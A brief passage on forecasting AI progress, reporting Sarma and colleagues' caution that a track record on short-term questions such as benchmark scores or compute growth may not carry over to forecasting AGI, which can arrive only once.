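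Forecasters can build a track record on short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or compute growth, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at these may not carry over to forecasting AGI. AGI can arrive only once, so even after it does, there would be only one result to score each forecaster on.
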